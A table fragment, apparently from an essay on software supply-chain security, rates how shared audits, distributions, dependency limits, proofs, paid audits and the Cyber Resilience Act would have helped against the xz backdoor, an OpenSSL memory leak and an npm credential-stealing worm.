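| Shared audits such as cargo-vet | Likely to shorten it: somebody has the job of reading accepted code | Likely to shorten it: auditors read the package that users install | Likely to stop it: the new version has no audit yet |
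| Linux distributions | No help: they shipped the flaw | Likely to shorten it: the backdoor was still in development versions when Freund found it | Likely to stop it for their own users, but most npm users go elsewhere |
| Limits on dependencies and agents | No help: the leaked memory belonged to the program itself | Likely to stop it: OpenSSH did not need to load xz | Likely to shorten it: a worm can't spread with passwords it can't reach |
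| Machine-checked proof | Likely to stop it: the missing check would have made the proof fail | No help: the backdoor was outside anything a proof would have covered | No help: the thief can publish code without a proof |
| Paid audits | Likely to shorten it: nobody had audited OpenSSL | No help: an audit of an earlier version would have found it clean | No help: the thief's version appears after the audit |
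| Cyber Resilience Act | Likely to shorten it: manufacturers must check components and report what they find | No help: xz had a good record, so a reasonable check would have passed it | No help: most malicious releases are gone before the first report is due |
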